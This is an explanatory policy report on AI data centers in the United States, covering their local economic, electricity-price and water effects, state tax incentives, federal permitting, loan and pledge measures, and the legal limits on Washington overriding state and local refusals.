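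In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (2026), Alvarez, Argente and colleagues also found gains in employment and wages. They predicted where data centers would go using fiber-optic cable routes and access points that predate the boom. These should be unrelated to whether a county was growing when the data centers arrived. The predictions were not related to differences in county economies before the expansion, which supports the method.

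Data centers probably create local jobs, but it is unclear whether they raise wages. Studies by Brookings and by Alvarez and colleagues both found that home prices rose, by 2% to 5% in the Brookings study. Higher prices benefit homeowners but make it more expensive to buy a home.

### Electricity bills

A new data center can make electricity cheaper or more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power lines and plants and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), which works out to 10 cents per kWh. Then a data center buys another 2 billion kWh. If serving it adds $100 million a year, the cost per kWh falls to about 9.2 cents. If serving it adds $400 million, the cost rises to about 11.7 cents, and other customers pay more unless the data center covers the difference.

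For most of the past decade, the first case seems to have been more common. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimated that every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4%. Companies may prefer to build in states with cheap power, so a simple comparison of states could be misleading. To address this, the study used the government's 1947 plan for interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables often follow these highways and attract data centers, but after accounting for population and economic output, the old plan should have no other effect on today's electricity prices.

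Two of the three authors work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from electric utilities, which profit from selling power to data centers. The highway plans are a fairly weak predictor of where data centers went, although the result passed a test designed for that problem. More importantly, the data end in 2024, and the authors warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect.

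In contrast, the Georgia Tech researchers found that electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data center opened, and Alvarez and colleagues found increases only after some time. The results may differ because early data centers used spare capacity and later ones needed new power plants and power lines.

Data centers don't explain most of the recent nationwide rise in electricity bills. Household rates have risen 33% since 2019, but average electricity prices for all customers have risen only 3% after inflation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center (reported in Utility Dive, 2026). The largest increases were in California, where utilities spent heavily on preventing wildfires, and in the Northeast.

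The clearest harm is in PJM, the grid that serves 65 million people in 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The last plant it needs sets the price for nearly all of them, so extra demand raises what PJM pays to nearly every plant. Data centers added $6.3 billion to the July 2026 auction's total of $16.4 billion, according to figures from the grid's independent monitor published by Utility Dive. Over four auctions, they added $29.4 billion.

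Customers are partly paying for data centers that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones that hadn't been built, Utility Dive reported. If companies cancel some of them, customers will have paid for capacity nobody needed.

Through July 2026, data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price through these auctions, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay $10.48 more a month if its supplier passed on that average cost in full. Customers of utilities that own many of their power plants, such as Dominion, are partly protected.

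Texas could see a similar increase. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled 371 announced projects there. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. More than two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices. Trump's promise that data centers would pay for their own power therefore doesn't fully protect households, because a company can pay for all the electricity and power lines it needs and still raise the market price for everyone else.

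### Water and noise

Researchers know less about water. Alvarez and colleagues found that withdrawals by public water systems rose after data centers arrived and stayed higher. That may cost little where water is plentiful, but a dry county might need new wells or pipes. Justice and Shepherd warned of short-term strain on water and sewer systems in Georgia, though they thought data centers might help pay to modernize those systems.

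None of these studies estimates the cost of noise. Average home prices rose in areas with data centers, so noise does not seem to lower property values across a whole area, but it could easily lower the value of the nearest homes.

### Is it "GOLD"?

Supporters of Trump's claim can also point to benefits to the wider economy. Justice and Shepherd estimated that each dollar of tax revenue Georgia gave up led to $2.86 of economic activity in the state, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on public services. WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway* emphasized this finding. In Virginia, JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. A governor who cares more about growth than about the budget could reasonably accept some lost tax revenue.

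Trump's promise is a fair description of Loudoun County but a large exaggeration for almost any state. The $9.1 billion is only a little over 1% of Virginia's economy, and no other state has a larger data center industry. Some of the $2.86 in Georgia is profit, which may go to shareholders elsewhere. Loudoun's success is also hard to repeat across the country, because if every state offers the same exemption, none gains an advantage and all lose revenue.

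### Terms that favor the host

A county usually gains money from data centers if it taxes both the buildings and the computers every year, values them properly and offers little or no tax discount. The county also takes less risk if it spends the money on things it can postpone. Loudoun County is using some of its data center revenue to build roads and schools with less borrowing, so if the industry shrinks, the county can delay a project instead of firing teachers.

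A state can keep its exemption but make it less generous. In April 2026 Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). Companies still get the exemption when they first build, but they pay tax when they replace servers.

Virginia lawmakers fought over the exemption for months in 2026 before keeping it. In return, they introduced a tax of 1.1 cents on each kWh that data centers use, which could raise up to $600 million a year, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. That would cover almost three-quarters of the $0.82 billion that the state loses on a year's investment if the exemption attracts only 30% of that investment. Part of the money will go to places with few data centers, such as Arlington and Alexandria.

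To protect households, regulators can make data centers pay for the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. WYDaily (2025) reported that from January 2027, certain large customers of Dominion must pay for at least 85% of the power-line capacity in their contracts and 60% of the generating capacity. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 30 will pay for 85 megawatts of lines and 60 of generation. These terms are enforceable, unlike the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge that seven technology companies signed in March 2026.

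Minimum payments don't solve the problem of higher wholesale prices, because the grid still needs more supply. In the Texas model, allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kWh. A state could ask companies to add new power plants along with their data centers, but gas turbines are in short supply, so this could delay projects by several years.

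## What can Washington offer states that want data centers?

The federal government can speed up some permits, lease its land, lend money for power plants and power lines, and let companies deduct equipment costs quickly. It has much less influence over county zoning boards and state utility commissions, where many projects succeed or fail. Trump's main agreement with friendly governors, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, is voluntary. In the month after his November 6 post, the administration does not appear to have announced any order, program, funding or deal with a governor to carry it out. On November 20, Trump also threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad.

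### Faster permits

Trump's July 2025 order on permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), is the closest thing to a standing offer. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. It also covers power lines, power plants and factories that supply data centers, if they are large enough or a cabinet secretary designates them. The order gives no extra help to projects in states that want them, although the secretaries could use their designation power to favor those states.

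Trump could not rewrite environmental laws by executive order, so he told agencies to use the flexibility those laws already give them:

- Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must study the effects of major federal actions. Trump told them to find or create "categorical exclusions", which spare certain kinds of project a detailed study because they normally do little harm.
- Under a 2015 law known as FAST-41, a federal council can publish a project's permit schedule online and press agencies to keep to it. They can still refuse the permit.
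- Under the Endangered Species Act, agencies can consult wildlife officials once about ten years of common construction work, instead of separately for each project.
- Under the Clean Water Act, builders need a permit to fill protected wetlands. The Army had to consider whether to create a standard nationwide permit for data center work.

Trump also told agencies to presume that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger an environmental study. A $10 billion data center could therefore receive a $4.9 billion federal loan without such a study.

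The savings depend on how much federal review a project would otherwise face. A company building on private farmland, with no federal money and no protected wetlands, may not need a study under the National Environmental Policy Act. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many parts of the order required changes to regulations, which take a long time and tend to lead to lawsuits.

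The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has mostly provided information. In May 2026 it launched a map that shows which agency, often a state or local one, issues each environmental permit at a given location (EPA, 2026). It also published a tool for finding polluted industrial sites that companies could reuse.

### Land and loans

The government can lease federal land or authorize its use under existing laws, including one that lets the military lease out land it doesn't need. The day after Trump signed the permitting order, the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Such sites often already have power lines and security.

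An offer of federal land is worth much more to some states than to others. The federal government owns about 80% of Nevada but less than 1% of Iowa, where farmland is plentiful anyway.

Loans are more flexible. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 lets the Department of Energy lend money for energy projects or guarantee private loans, repaying the lender if the borrower can't. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for its data centers. In October 2025 the department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to the utility American Electric Power to upgrade about 5,000 miles of power lines in five states.

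A federal loan that lowers the interest rate by one percentage point saves a company borrowing $1 billion about $10 million a year at first. That helps, but Constellation had announced the restart more than a year before it got the loan.

In the permitting order, Trump also asked the Secretary of Commerce to start an initiative offering loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. But the whole order depends on funding from Congress, which would also have to approve any new tax break.

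### Power plants and the grid

Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states. States regulate what utilities charge their customers and usually decide whether a power plant may be built.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) matters most when a data center wants to connect directly to a power plant. In November 2024, it refused to let a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania increase its direct supply to an Amazon data center from 300 to 480 megawatts. In December 2025, it ordered the grid operator PJM to write clearer rules for such arrangements. Clearer rules could save companies years of argument, but they wouldn't increase the supply of electricity.

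The Secretary of Energy can also order a power plant to keep running in an emergency. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open, and has repeatedly renewed the order. This keeps more electricity on the grid, but customers have to pay for an aging plant its owner wanted to shut.

The best precedent for "working with" states may be an agreement from January 2026. The administration and a group of Mid-Atlantic governors backed a plan for more than $15 billion of new power plants in PJM's region, according to the EPA. Data centers would pay for the plants built for them even if they didn't use the electricity, and the plan would limit what existing plants could earn in PJM's capacity auctions. The Democrats Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland took part, so Trump has cooperated with governors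 who disagree with him on much else. But neither he nor the governors run PJM, which has to organize the purchases under rules that FERC approves.

### The tax deduction

The most valuable federal benefit may be the right to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, which Congress permanently restored in July 2025. Companies would otherwise spread the deduction for servers over about six tax years.

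At a 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $1 billion of servers cuts its tax bill by $210 million, whether it deducts the cost immediately or over several years. Deducting it immediately is worth about $31 million more to a company that wants a 10% annual return. Companies generally can't do this with the cost of the building, which they usually deduct over 39 years.

This benefit does little to help a governor attract data centers, since a company gets the same federal deduction in Texas as in New York. The deduction does favor the United States over other countries, because equipment used mainly abroad doesn't qualify.

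### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI to "build, bring, or buy" the new power they need, and to pay for the power lines and other upgrades their data centers require. They must keep paying even if they don't use the electricity. They also promise to hire and train local people and, when possible, to let the grid use their backup generators during shortages. Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026, and the companies signed it on March 4.

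On July 23, Trump extended the pledge to 23 Republican governors, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives and 28 data center developers, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. The Associated Press counted 27 developers. Spokespeople for Shapiro and Moore, who had joined the January agreement, said neither governor was invited.

The pledge contains no penalty for breaking it and names nobody to check whether companies comply. In the White House's *RATEPAYER PROTECTION PLEDGE PROCLAMATION* (2026), Trump declared that the companies "guarantee" their energy needs won't raise household electricity costs, but the proclamation gives a family whose bill rises no obvious way to recover the money. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, described the approach as industry self-commitment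 instead of new legal requirements.

State utility commissions can make parts of the pledge binding by writing them into the rates that large customers pay. Jeff Dennis, who runs the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that adding utilities and governors made a "meaningful difference" for this reason. He thought the companies' promise to bring their own power was harder to carry out, because utilities disagree about whether their customers may buy power directly in the market.

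One way to judge the companies' commitment is by how they react when a state tries to make it law. They were resisting such an effort in California, according to *President Trump expands AI data center 'ratepayer protection pledge'* (Morales, 2026). A company may have good reasons to object to the details of a particular bill, but this resistance suggests that the voluntary version suits the industry better.

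Trump went further than the pledge and promised that families' electricity bills would "actually come down". But ABC News' *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026) cited a forecast by the consulting firm ICF that rising demand could increase monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030.

### From a Louisiana field to a working data center

Meta's huge data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, shows how the decisions are divided. Meta announced the project in December 2024 on farmland the state had bought years earlier, hoping to attract a factory. The state's utility, Entergy, agreed to supply the power.

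| Step | Who decides | Washington's part |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The state, as the seller | None |
| Sales and property tax terms | State legislature and local officials | None |
| Building on wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | Issues the permit, if the site needs one |
| Air pollution from gas plants | State environmental department | Sets standards under the Clean Air Act |
| New power plants and Meta's electricity contract | Louisiana Public Service Commission | None |
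| Connection to the grid | Entergy and the regional grid operator, MISO | FERC approves MISO's rules |
| Servers and chips | Meta and its suppliers | First-year tax deduction |
| Switching on | Entergy and MISO | Sets reliability standards |

The biggest public decision came in August 2025, when the state's elected utility commissioners voted 4 to 1 to let Entergy build three gas plants. Together the plants would have a capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, more than that of two large nuclear reactors, and Entergy planned to finish them in 2028 and 2029. Federal officials had no vote, and a faster wetlands permit would have helped Meta little if the commissioners had refused.

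Louisiana was very willing to host the project. Governor Jeff Landry says revenue from it paid for five-figure bonuses for the parish's teachers. Louisiana's own land, tax terms and utility commission made the project possible.

Elsewhere, local approval is often the main obstacle. Levy (2026) reported in *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics*, an Associated Press article from August, that a growing number of projects had been losing votes on zoning or permitting boards. No federal program requires a county to rezone farmland. Portuondo and Brugger (2026) reported in *Pressure grows on House GOP leaders to act on data centers* that even House Republican leaders described hosting a data center as a local choice.

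Water is also mainly a state and local matter. A city may own the water system, and state commissions regulate many private ones. A company that leases federal land in a dry county still has to find a water supplier.

Washington can help somewhat with the shortage of gas turbines and transformers, because factories that make them can qualify for faster permits under the July 2025 order. But a new factory takes years to build, and a factory that opens in 2029 will do little for a governor who wants a data center running in 2028.

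### What followed the post

Trump wrote that he "will work with" states that want to get rich, which implies that something new was coming. News coverage through early December doesn't connect any new measure to the post. The administration already had its permitting order, its loans and the pledge before November 6.

A month is little time to set up a government program, and officials may be negotiating privately with governors. But Trump could have taken smaller steps immediately, such as naming an official for governors to call or bringing the willing ones together in Washington, as he did in July.

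Instead he told communities to bargain for themselves. At a news conference on November 20, he advised them to "make the deal" and said of the companies, "They have plenty of money. Take it" (Rainey, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*, Fiscal Times, 2026). This is decent advice for a town with a good site. Companies had begun promising to take fewer public subsidies, keep fewer secrets or pay communities more, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). But a town can negotiate these terms without help from Washington.

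### A "tremendous tax"

Trump made his only new proposal at the same news conference. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he said. He immediately corrected himself, saying they could, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them." He called it a "breaking story" and admitted he had not told his own officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said he would not allow a proposed data center in Finland to go ahead.

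His reason was that "China will take all of them" if data centers went abroad. He may have meant that China would get American technology, since Nvidia chips had recently turned up there despite a ban on selling them to China. That argument would be weaker for Finland, a NATO ally, than for some other countries.

Trump did not specify a tax rate, a start date or which companies would pay, and he does not appear to have clarified the plan since. He can't impose the tax alone, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax (Bragg, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, Axios, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January. Congress couldn't tax the chips as companies ship them to Finland, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but it could tax the companies' foreign profits.

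Trump has more power to block chip exports. The Commerce Department already requires licenses to send advanced AI chips to China and could extend the requirement to other countries. That would slow data center construction abroad without a tax, but it would reduce American chipmakers' sales and anger allies.

Companies often have good reasons to build data centers abroad. In a comment published with Bragg's report, the Axios journalist Ina Fried listed reliability, faster responses for nearby users, and laws that require companies to process data in a particular country or region. A penalty would bring few of those data centers to the United States. It might redirect some AI training, which can happen far from users, but companies would still need an American county willing to approve the building and a utility able to power it.

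### The governors

No governor seems to have publicly accepted or rejected Trump's November offer. Their earlier positions give some idea of who might be interested.

The White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) collects July statements praising the pledge from five Republican governors: Jim Pillen of Nebraska, Brian Kemp of Georgia, Jeff Landry of Louisiana, Spencer Cox of Utah and Brad Little of Idaho. All five stressed protecting households from higher electricity costs, so their support for data centers was conditional. Cox wrote that Utah welcomed innovation, "but not at the expense of hardworking families".

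Signing the pledge did not require a governor to accept more data centers. Greg Abbott of Texas signed it only weeks before he paused new projects. He also promised to try to end the state's tax break, Levy reported.

Democratic governors have been more skeptical, though not all have refused. Kathy Hochul's moratorium in New York, which Trump called a "terrible decision", was due to last a year (King, 2026, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*). Shapiro once recruited data centers to Pennsylvania, but in August he said they would no longer get faster permits or a tax exemption unless they met certain standards, including paying the full cost of their electricity and limiting their water use. Those conditions overlap with the pledge, so Shapiro could be a plausible partner if Trump wanted a Democratic one.

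On November 22 the National Governors Association published bipartisan principles for governing AI, which it hoped would inform the incoming Congress. Moore, its chair, said governors agreed that AI brought "both opportunities and risks" and that "humans must stay in control" (*Governors Call for AI Action*, 2026). Cox, who had praised Trump's pledge, helped lead the work, so he also wanted states to have a say in how the country regulates AI.

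Trump still has many potential partners, because mostly Republican states had 75% of the data centers being built and 80% of those planned, according to research cited in CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). But in January he will lose at least two of the governors who signed the pledge, Abbott and Kemp. Their Democratic successors campaigned on regulating data centers, according to Merino's *Data centers face uphill battle with incoming Democratic governors* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

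## Can Washington override states that refuse data centers?

Under current law, Washington mostly can't override states that refuse data centers. Trump can't cancel a state's moratorium or a county's zoning decision by executive order, and his administration's legal campaign against the states is mainly about AI software, not data centers. Congress could probably give companies a federal right to build, but it has shown little interest, and Democrats take over both houses in January. In the meantime, Washington can lease out federal land, attach conditions to some grants and support developers in court.

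### Software and buildings

Some state laws govern AI systems and may require a company to test a model, disclose how it works or pay for harm it causes. For example, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI played a part. Other state and local rules govern buildings, including where a company can put a data center and whether it gets power and water. A state could ban all new data centers without regulating AI software, or do the reverse.

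The refusals that annoy Trump are mostly about buildings. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York told the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Her office said the freeze would last up to a year, but her order contains no such limit, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

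Trump claimed in a post that Hochul had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built" (Reisman, 2026, *Trump knocks Hochul’s data center moratorium*). That is wrong, since her order doesn't cover smaller projects or applications that were already complete. He also demanded that New York change its policy "IMMEDIATELY" (PYMNTS, *New York’s First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium May Not Be the Last*). But the federal government does not appear to have sued New York over the order.

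### The December 2025 order

Trump's main order against state AI laws is White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed on December 11, 2025. He complained that 50 different sets of rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, and that some states force developers to put "ideological bias" into their models. He gave several agencies work to do:

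- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies had to consider whether they could refuse discretionary grants to states that pass or enforce such laws.
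- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a law to preempt state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy.

Trump told the advisers not to propose preempting lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", except through "generally applicable permitting reforms", such as faster permits for all large construction projects. According to The Next Web (2026), the exemption for state rules came close to describing what Hochul later did.

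The exemption doesn't protect New York, because it only limits what the advisers may recommend, and Congress can ignore their recommendations. But it shows that seven months before he attacked Hochul, Trump was willing to leave data centers largely to the states.

### What the order has achieved

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department's evaluation was due on March 11, but the department still had not published it in May, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026).

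The delay held up other parts of the order. The broadband penalty applies to laws identified in the evaluation, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes the evaluation. The penalty could affect billions of dollars, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, but no state appears to have lost a grant because of an AI law.

The task force's best-known case concerns Colorado, the only state whose AI law Trump singled out in the order. Colorado had passed a law to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by software used for decisions such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. According to the law firm Proskauer, this seems to have been the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

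The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, explains the department's view that Colorado was forcing developers to discriminate by race or sex to avoid unequal results, while also allowing them to discriminate to promote diversity. A court could accept this argument without deciding whether Washington can preempt state AI laws.

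No court has ruled on it. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, and on May 14 it replaced the law with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The administration can claim at most some of the credit for the change, because efforts to amend the law were already under way when xAI sued. In July, a new federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the repealed Colorado law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

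Companies have also sued without the government. In July, xAI challenged a Minnesota law that bans software that creates fake nude images and sets a penalty of $500,000 per violation. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed.

The Justice Department has also intervened over a data center in a state that welcomed it. The NAACP, a civil rights group, accuses xAI of running dozens of gas turbines without a permit to power a $20 billion data center in Mississippi. In June, the department asked the court to dismiss the group's lawsuit, arguing that Mississippi was responsible for any permits and had decided that xAI didn't need one, according to Daly and Condon (2026), in *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss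 air pollution lawsuit*. By October, it was seeking a declaration that it had the power to end the case, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. Having defended Mississippi's authority over permits, the government would find it awkward to deny that New York has the same authority.

### Congress keeps trying

Only Congress can set the national standard Trump wants, and it has repeatedly failed to do so. In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters then tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill, but that failed too.

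In March 2026, the White House published a National AI Legislative Framework, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes as part of the same campaign. The framework called on Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws but let states keep their zoning power over AI infrastructure.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required leading developers to be audited twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

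The latest major proposal is a Senate draft from September. It would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care") and let the government block unsafe models. In return, it would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these proposals appears to let companies build a data center where a state or county has refused one. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), for example, describes the June draft as covering laws related to AI development.

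Republicans keep their majorities until January 3, but they would need Democratic votes to pass a bill in the Senate. From then on, Democrats will need Trump's signature. The two sides could still agree on a standard for AI models that gives Democrats mandatory testing and Trump preemption. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. A deal to override data center moratoriums is much less likely, since many Democrats have just won by campaigning for restrictions.

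### What the Constitution allows

Congress can override state law by passing a law that conflicts with it, and federal agencies can do so through regulations if Congress has given them the authority. A president can't do it alone. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas obey an international court's ruling.

Congress has limits too. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make states choose between regulating radioactive waste as it wished and taking ownership of the waste. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court ruled that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. Washington therefore can't order a county board to approve a data center or a state agency to issue a permit.

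Congress also can't directly forbid states to pass laws. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The Court explained that a federal law can preempt state law only if it rests on one of Congress's constitutional powers and regulates private people or companies, not the states themselves.

So a law stating that "no state may adopt a data center moratorium" would be risky. A law giving companies a right to build data centers that meet federal standards would be much safer, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and data centers serve customers across state lines. Congress could also let states do the permitting under federal standards and have a federal agency take over in states that declined.

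Congress has already written a milder law for cell towers. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, local governments decide where towers go, but they can't prohibit wireless service. They must decide within a reasonable time, put any refusal in writing and support it with evidence. A company can sue if they don't. A similar law for data centers would make an open-ended moratorium hard to defend, though it would not guarantee approval.

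The federal government can also attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Such conditions must be clear, serve the general welfare, relate to the purpose of the money and not require anything unconstitutional. They also can't put so much pressure on states that they amount to compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court did not let Congress threaten to take all Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the program, which provides health coverage to people with low incomes. It called the threat "a gun to the head"; the money made up over 10% of an average state's budget.

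Trump's broadband condition is probably small enough to pass that test, but it has other weaknesses. When Congress created the program in 2021, it did not tie the money to states' AI laws, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without Congress's authorization. The broadband money must also be related to AI laws. Trump seems to have anticipated this objection, because he told the Commerce Department to explain how differing state rules threaten broadband projects.

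Without a federal AI law, the task force can argue that a state is unconstitutionally burdening interstate commerce. That argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) predicted that Trump's order would face legal hurdles. A local moratorium on buildings would be even harder to challenge than a state AI law because it doesn't regulate anything outside the state.

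### Developers in court

Developers can do more than Washington about some local refusals because they can claim in court that a government violated their own rights. They have accused local officials of exceeding their authority and denying them due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

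One of the clearest tests is in Trenton, Ohio, which changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers. About 80% of voters there later approved a ban on data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis, which was already working on a 250-megawatt project, sued the city in federal court on November 12, according to Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. Prologis argues that it gained a "vested" right to finish the project by getting permits and spending heavily in reliance on them.

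A company that has only bought land or applied for a permit usually has a weaker case. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a data center developer's challenge to a moratorium, partly because the company had been inconsistent about which property right it claimed. The developer can sue again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

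The Justice Department could support developers in such cases, as it supported xAI in Colorado. But winning a vested-rights case saves only projects that are well advanced, and doesn't force a town to accept new ones.

### Federal land and energy law

The Constitution gives Congress broad power over federal land, so a county generally can't use zoning to block a project there. But state environmental law can still apply. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest. Congress has also made federal facilities follow state air pollution rules. A state could therefore hold up a data center on federal land by refusing an air permit for its gas turbines, provided it had a lawful reason.

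Federal energy law could help a company get fuel and electricity to a site. FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves interstate gas pipelines, and a pipeline company with its approval can take the land it needs, even land owned by a state. In 2021, Congress strengthened FERC's authority to approve certain interstate power lines that a state has rejected. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of connecting users that draw more than 20 megawatts to interstate power lines. But no similar law lets FERC approve a data center, and states still control local power lines and retail electricity sales.

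### What could happen in Texas

The most important conflict may come in Texas, which has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on "any new permits" until lawmakers pass protections for Texans (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). She takes office on January 19, a week after the legislature convenes.

She can build on Greg Abbott's earlier decision to halt many approvals. In an August 3 letter, he told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center waiting for a connection before approving any more, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). In September, he told the state environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audits were complete.

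Companies had asked ERCOT to connect more than 474 gigawatts of new demand, over five times the grid's record, and about 90% of it was for data centers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Many of those projects may never be built, because developers often apply in several places. ERCOT had been about to choose a first group, called Batch Zero, which could have received most of the power available until 2032, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*. It stopped the Batch Zero study after Abbott's letter.

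About 300 large data centers could face delays, but many other projects fall outside the August directive, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Data centers already running can continue, according to the law firm Linklaters.

| Decision | Who makes it | What Hinojosa can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the main grid | ERCOT, overseen by the utility commission | Urge them to keep the pause; nominate commissioners as terms end |
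| State air and water permits | The environmental commission | The same |
| Sales tax exemption | Legislature | Propose repeal; veto bills |
| New rules on household bills, water, union labor and secrecy | Legislature | Propose them; call special sessions |
| Zoning inside a city | City council | Nothing directly |
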